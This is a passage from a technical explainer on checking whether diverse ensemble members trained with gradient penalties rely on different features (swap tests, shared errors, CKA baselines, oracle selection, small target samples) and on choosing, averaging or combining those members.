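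The accuracy cut-off should not be strict. On the four-block collages, the small network reaches only 68.7% when the CIFAR-10 photograph is the sole predictive block. A member that uses only the photograph will score about the same on ordinary validation collages, so a 95% cut-off would discard it. A digit detector scores 99.7% on those collages. Teney and colleagues explain more generally in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that shapes are often more ambiguous than blue skies, so a good shape detector can make more mistakes on ordinary photographs than a sky detector.

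### Swapping one feature at a time

The next check is a table showing how each member does on a set of tests, one for each suspected feature. Each test changes the feature so that it no longer predicts the label and leaves everything else the same. On MNIST-CIFAR, Shah and colleagues replaced the feature with one from a randomly drawn image, and Yunis replaced it with one from the opposite class.

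On a two-class task, a member that relies entirely on the swapped feature falls to 50% accuracy when the replacement is random and to 0% when it comes from the opposite class. The second result is easier to interpret, because a score of 50% could also mean that the altered images confuse the member, while a score near zero means that its answers follow the swapped feature.

In this invented example, three members are trained on the bird photographs. Both tests swap in content from the opposite class, so one gives a bird the background from a non-bird photograph, and the other replaces the bird with a non-bird object.

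| Member (invented numbers) | Ordinary validation accuracy | Background swapped | Object swapped | Mean squared cosine with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 2% | 98% | 0.01 |
| B | 98% | 3% | 97% | 0.02 |
| C | 99% | 1% | 98% | 0.01 |

The three members' input gradients are almost orthogonal, but all three detect the sky. They may each rely on a different patch of it. In a shape detector's row, the two swap results would be reversed.

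Accuracy after a swap can miss a feature that a member relies on less than another. If a member computes $0.6x_1+0.4x_2$, where $x_1$ is the sky and $x_2$ is the shape, swapping the shape lowers its output for a training bird from 1 to 0.2. The member still answers "bird", so its accuracy does not change. Recording the average change in the output as well reveals the reliance on shape.

Swaps on real photographs usually involve cutting out the object and pasting it onto another background, and a member may react to the seams. Pasting some objects onto a different background of the same kind is a useful control, because accuracy should barely change unless the seams affect the member. A larger limitation is that a swap test covers only the features someone thought to test. A member that does well on every swap may rely on a feature missing from the table, or on several features that can substitute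 for one another.

### When nobody has named the features

With labelled data from a shifted distribution, we can compare the members' mistakes without a list of features. Suppose two members are each wrong on 200 of 1,000 images. If their mistakes were independent, they would share about 40. If they share 180, they are close to duplicates. The number of shared mistakes needs a baseline from two networks that differ only in their seed. We also have to consider accuracy, because adding random noise to a member's output changes which mistakes it makes without giving it a new feature.

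Gradient maps can suggest which features a member uses. On the collages, averaging the size of the gradients over ten test images was enough to show which block each member used. Maps are less dependable when the user does not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on planted image artefacts. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective at revealing artefacts unknown to the user, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated reliance on an artefact that the model did not use. Maps are therefore useful for finding features to check with the swap test, but they are a poor substitute for the test itself.

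Different maps do not guarantee different answers either. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues show three members answering whether the man to the right of a hammer is wearing glasses. The members' maps highlight different regions of the photograph, but all three wrongly answer yes.

The last check is a similarity score that training did not optimise, compared with the same score for networks trained from different seeds. After a gradient penalty, this could be CKA between the members' activations. After a CKA penalty, it could be the similarity of their loss gradients, which is how Yunis found that training had lowered CKA between his language models without changing their behaviour. If the second score stays at the baseline, that strongly suggests that training reduced the penalty without making the members rely on different features. A change in the score is weaker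 evidence that they do, since activations the members don't use can also change CKA.

### How many members and how strong a penalty

The dimension of the data manifold roughly limits the number of members when the penalty includes the manifold constraint. For the Camelyon17 features, Teney and colleagues estimated this dimension at 12, and accuracy levelled off at about 10 to 14 members. The useful number can be far lower, as on the collages, where four members covered all four blocks. It makes sense to start with four or eight members and double the number until the larger collection adds no new pattern to the swap table and does not improve accuracy on shifted validation data.

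For each size, one can start with a weak penalty and strengthen it until the members' separate losses begin to rise. The strongest penalty at which most members still fit is a reasonable first choice to check against the swap table. The exact strength may not matter much. With 12 members on the collages, accuracy was stable over a range of weights for both the orthogonality and the manifold penalty, although each combination had only one run.

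When some members fail to converge, the data may contain fewer usable features than there are members. Teney and colleagues suggest that the number that converge could measure how underspecified a task is, but they left testing this to future work. Members may also fail because the penalty is too strong, or because the remaining feature needs a larger network or longer training. Retraining with new seeds, a weaker penalty and a longer schedule helps to tell these causes apart. If about the same number converge every time, a shortage of features is the likelier cause. Even then, the number that converge can exceed the number of meaningful features, because three members that each detect sky in a different patch would all converge.

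### What oracle selection overstates

Most of the main gains reported for gradient penalties come from oracle selection, which reports the best member's test score, and part of that score can be luck. Suppose 64 members all have a true accuracy of 65%, and the test set has 500 images. If their mistakes were independent, the best of them would score about 70%. When members share most of their mistakes, their scores differ less by chance, so oracle selection inflates the score of a diverse collection more than that of a plain ensemble of the same size.

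With 32 members, the gradient penalty averaged 76.9% over the four collage test sets, but each set's score came from a different member, chosen for that set. The member that scored 79.3% on house numbers scored 51.0% on digits and 51.4% on photographs. Even a member that classified one block perfectly and guessed on the others would average only 62.5%, about the same as ordinary training. The penalty therefore helps only if the user knows which conditions to expect and can choose a member to match.

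Teney and colleagues defend reporting the best member's score on three grounds. First, it shows what an ideal selection method would achieve, even if nobody has invented that method yet. Second, in a real application, people would choose a member using separate validation data from the shifted distribution, never the test set. Third, rival methods that train a single model have also been implicitly selected by test results, because methods that don't improve those results rarely get published. They cite a review by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which every method tested lost its advantage without heavy tuning and early stopping on shifted data.

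The first argument is sound if the question is whether useful members exist. The third is fair as criticism of the field, but it doesn't help a user predict accuracy. On PACS, the test images were also used to decide when to stop fine-tuning the shared ResNet-18. This makes comparisons with other papers less certain, though it doesn't favour the penalty over the paper's own baseline, which used the same features. A simple remedy is to choose the member on one half of the labelled shifted data and report its accuracy on the other half.

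### When higher validation accuracy means lower accuracy elsewhere

Choosing members by ordinary validation accuracy can be worse than choosing at random. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, compared accuracy in distribution (ID) with accuracy out of distribution (OOD) for thousands of classifiers on Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of each of the benchmark's ten pretrained networks, with ten seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained sets of 24 classifiers with the dot-product penalty.

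For nearly every pretrained network, the ordinary classifiers with higher accuracy on images from the training hospitals had lower accuracy on images from the test hospital. Most of this pattern came from differences in training length, since the seeds made little difference. The penalised classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies, which made the pattern obvious. Accuracy on the training and test hospitals first rose together, then accuracy on the training hospitals kept rising while accuracy on the test hospital fell.

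A small example in the spirit of their theorem shows how this can happen. Let the target $y$ have variance 1, and let shape and sky each equal $y$ plus independent noise. The noise in the shape always has variance 1. The noise in the sky has variance 0.25 in the training data and 4 elsewhere. The best linear prediction from shape alone is half the shape value, with a mean squared error of 0.5 everywhere. With both features, the best weights on the training data are $\tfrac16$ for shape and $\tfrac23$ for sky, and the error becomes

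$$\left(\tfrac16\right)^2+\left(\tfrac16\right)^2\cdot1+\left(\tfrac23\right)^2 s,$$

where $s$ is the variance of the noise in the sky. This is 0.17 on the training distribution and 1.83 on the shifted data. Adding the sky makes the model better on one and worse on the other whenever $s$ exceeds 1 after the shift.

Earlier large studies had found no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues show how those studies could have missed it. The trend disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten pretrained networks together. They then tested five more datasets with ordinary training methods and found some trade-off on four. It was clear on Waterbirds and on sorting research abstracts from different years, and slight on yearbook portraits. On toxic comments it was pronounced only when they fine-tuned the whole network. Hospital readmission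 records showed mostly the usual positive relation.

They acknowledge that they cannot say how common such cases are. But a user can't tell in advance which kind of dataset they have, so discarding every member below the top validation accuracy is risky. Stopping each member's training at its best validation accuracy is risky for the same reason. Saving each member at several points in training lets the user choose among the saved versions later.

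### A small labelled sample from the target

Choosing among the members requires information from outside the training distribution, but a small sample may be enough. On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues held out 1% of the test hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, and found a 99.87% correlation between the models' accuracy on them and on the full test set. Accuracy on the validation hospital was a poorer guide, since the members that scored best there were usually not the best on the test hospital.

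The sample may be too small to separate models with similar accuracy, even though the correlation is that high across models whose accuracies vary widely. With 900 images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. The sample also has to represent the target, which a few slides from one patient would not.

Even fewer labels can be enough when two members use very different features. On a two-class task, exactly one of them is right wherever they disagree, so only those images need labels. Suppose the better member is right on 90% of the disagreements. If we label five of them at random and choose the member that is right on most, we pick the better one 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues also use a small amount of added supervision to choose among the classifiers that DivDis trains.

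The labelled examples used to choose a member should reflect the mixture of cases the model will be used on. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two large vision-language models and found that increasing the share of examples with spurious correlations in the fine-tuning data raised accuracy on such examples and lowered it on the others. Similarly, a member chosen only on images of pigeons against pavements could be a poor choice for a collection that is mostly birds in flight.

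Methods that predict accuracy without labels cannot yet replace labels. In the benchmark *ODP-Bench* (2025), agreement between models ranked accuracy well on most single categories of PACS, with rank correlations from 0.68 to 0.92. The prediction methods failed on datasets whose groups come from a strong spurious correlation, which are the datasets for which people train diverse members.

### Averaging, picking, combining or warning

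Averaging the members avoids having to choose one, and it can help even if every member uses a shortcut. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that different irrelevant features cause different errors after a shift, so relying on many of them lowers the risk of failure. If five members use different shortcuts, and each shortcut is still right 70% of the time independently of the others, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. But if each shortcut is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, which is worse than using any one member.

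Averaging brings a shortcut back when most members use it, or when the few that do are very confident. If two shape detectors give the pigeon on the pavement log-odds of 2 for "bird" and one sky detector gives it $-5$, the mean of the log-odds is $-0.33$, and the ensemble predicts "not bird". Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.59, so the ensemble correctly predicts "bird". With two such sky detectors and one shape detector, both averages would be wrong. Diverse training does not prevent such a majority, since on the collages more members relied on the digits and clothes than on the other two blocks.

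Averaging the members works better when the test data resemble the training data or when several features remain useful. On ordinary yes/no questions about photographs, averaging three members trained with both penalties gave 69.7%, compared with 68.7% for the best single member. Picking one member works better when one feature is known to be right and the rest are shortcuts. If several members each use part of the right solution, such as beaks, wings and tails, the user can select those members and distil them into one model. This keeps the useful features and leaves out shortcuts such as the sky, but any mistake in the selection carries over into the new model.

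The remaining option is to keep the members separate and treat disagreement as a warning. It suits cases where a person can look at the images they disagree on, because disagreement does not show which member is right. Yunis suspects this is why weighting his language models by their disagreement did not help.

Less accurate members disagree more often on ordinary images, so the warning leads to more checking. If two members are each independently wrong on 5% of ordinary images, they disagree on 9.5% of them. On the collages, a digit detector and a photograph detector would disagree on about 31% of ordinary images, almost always because the photograph detector is wrong. Measuring this rate on validation data shows how much checking the warning would require. Agreement between the members is reassuring only if the swap table shows that they use different features.
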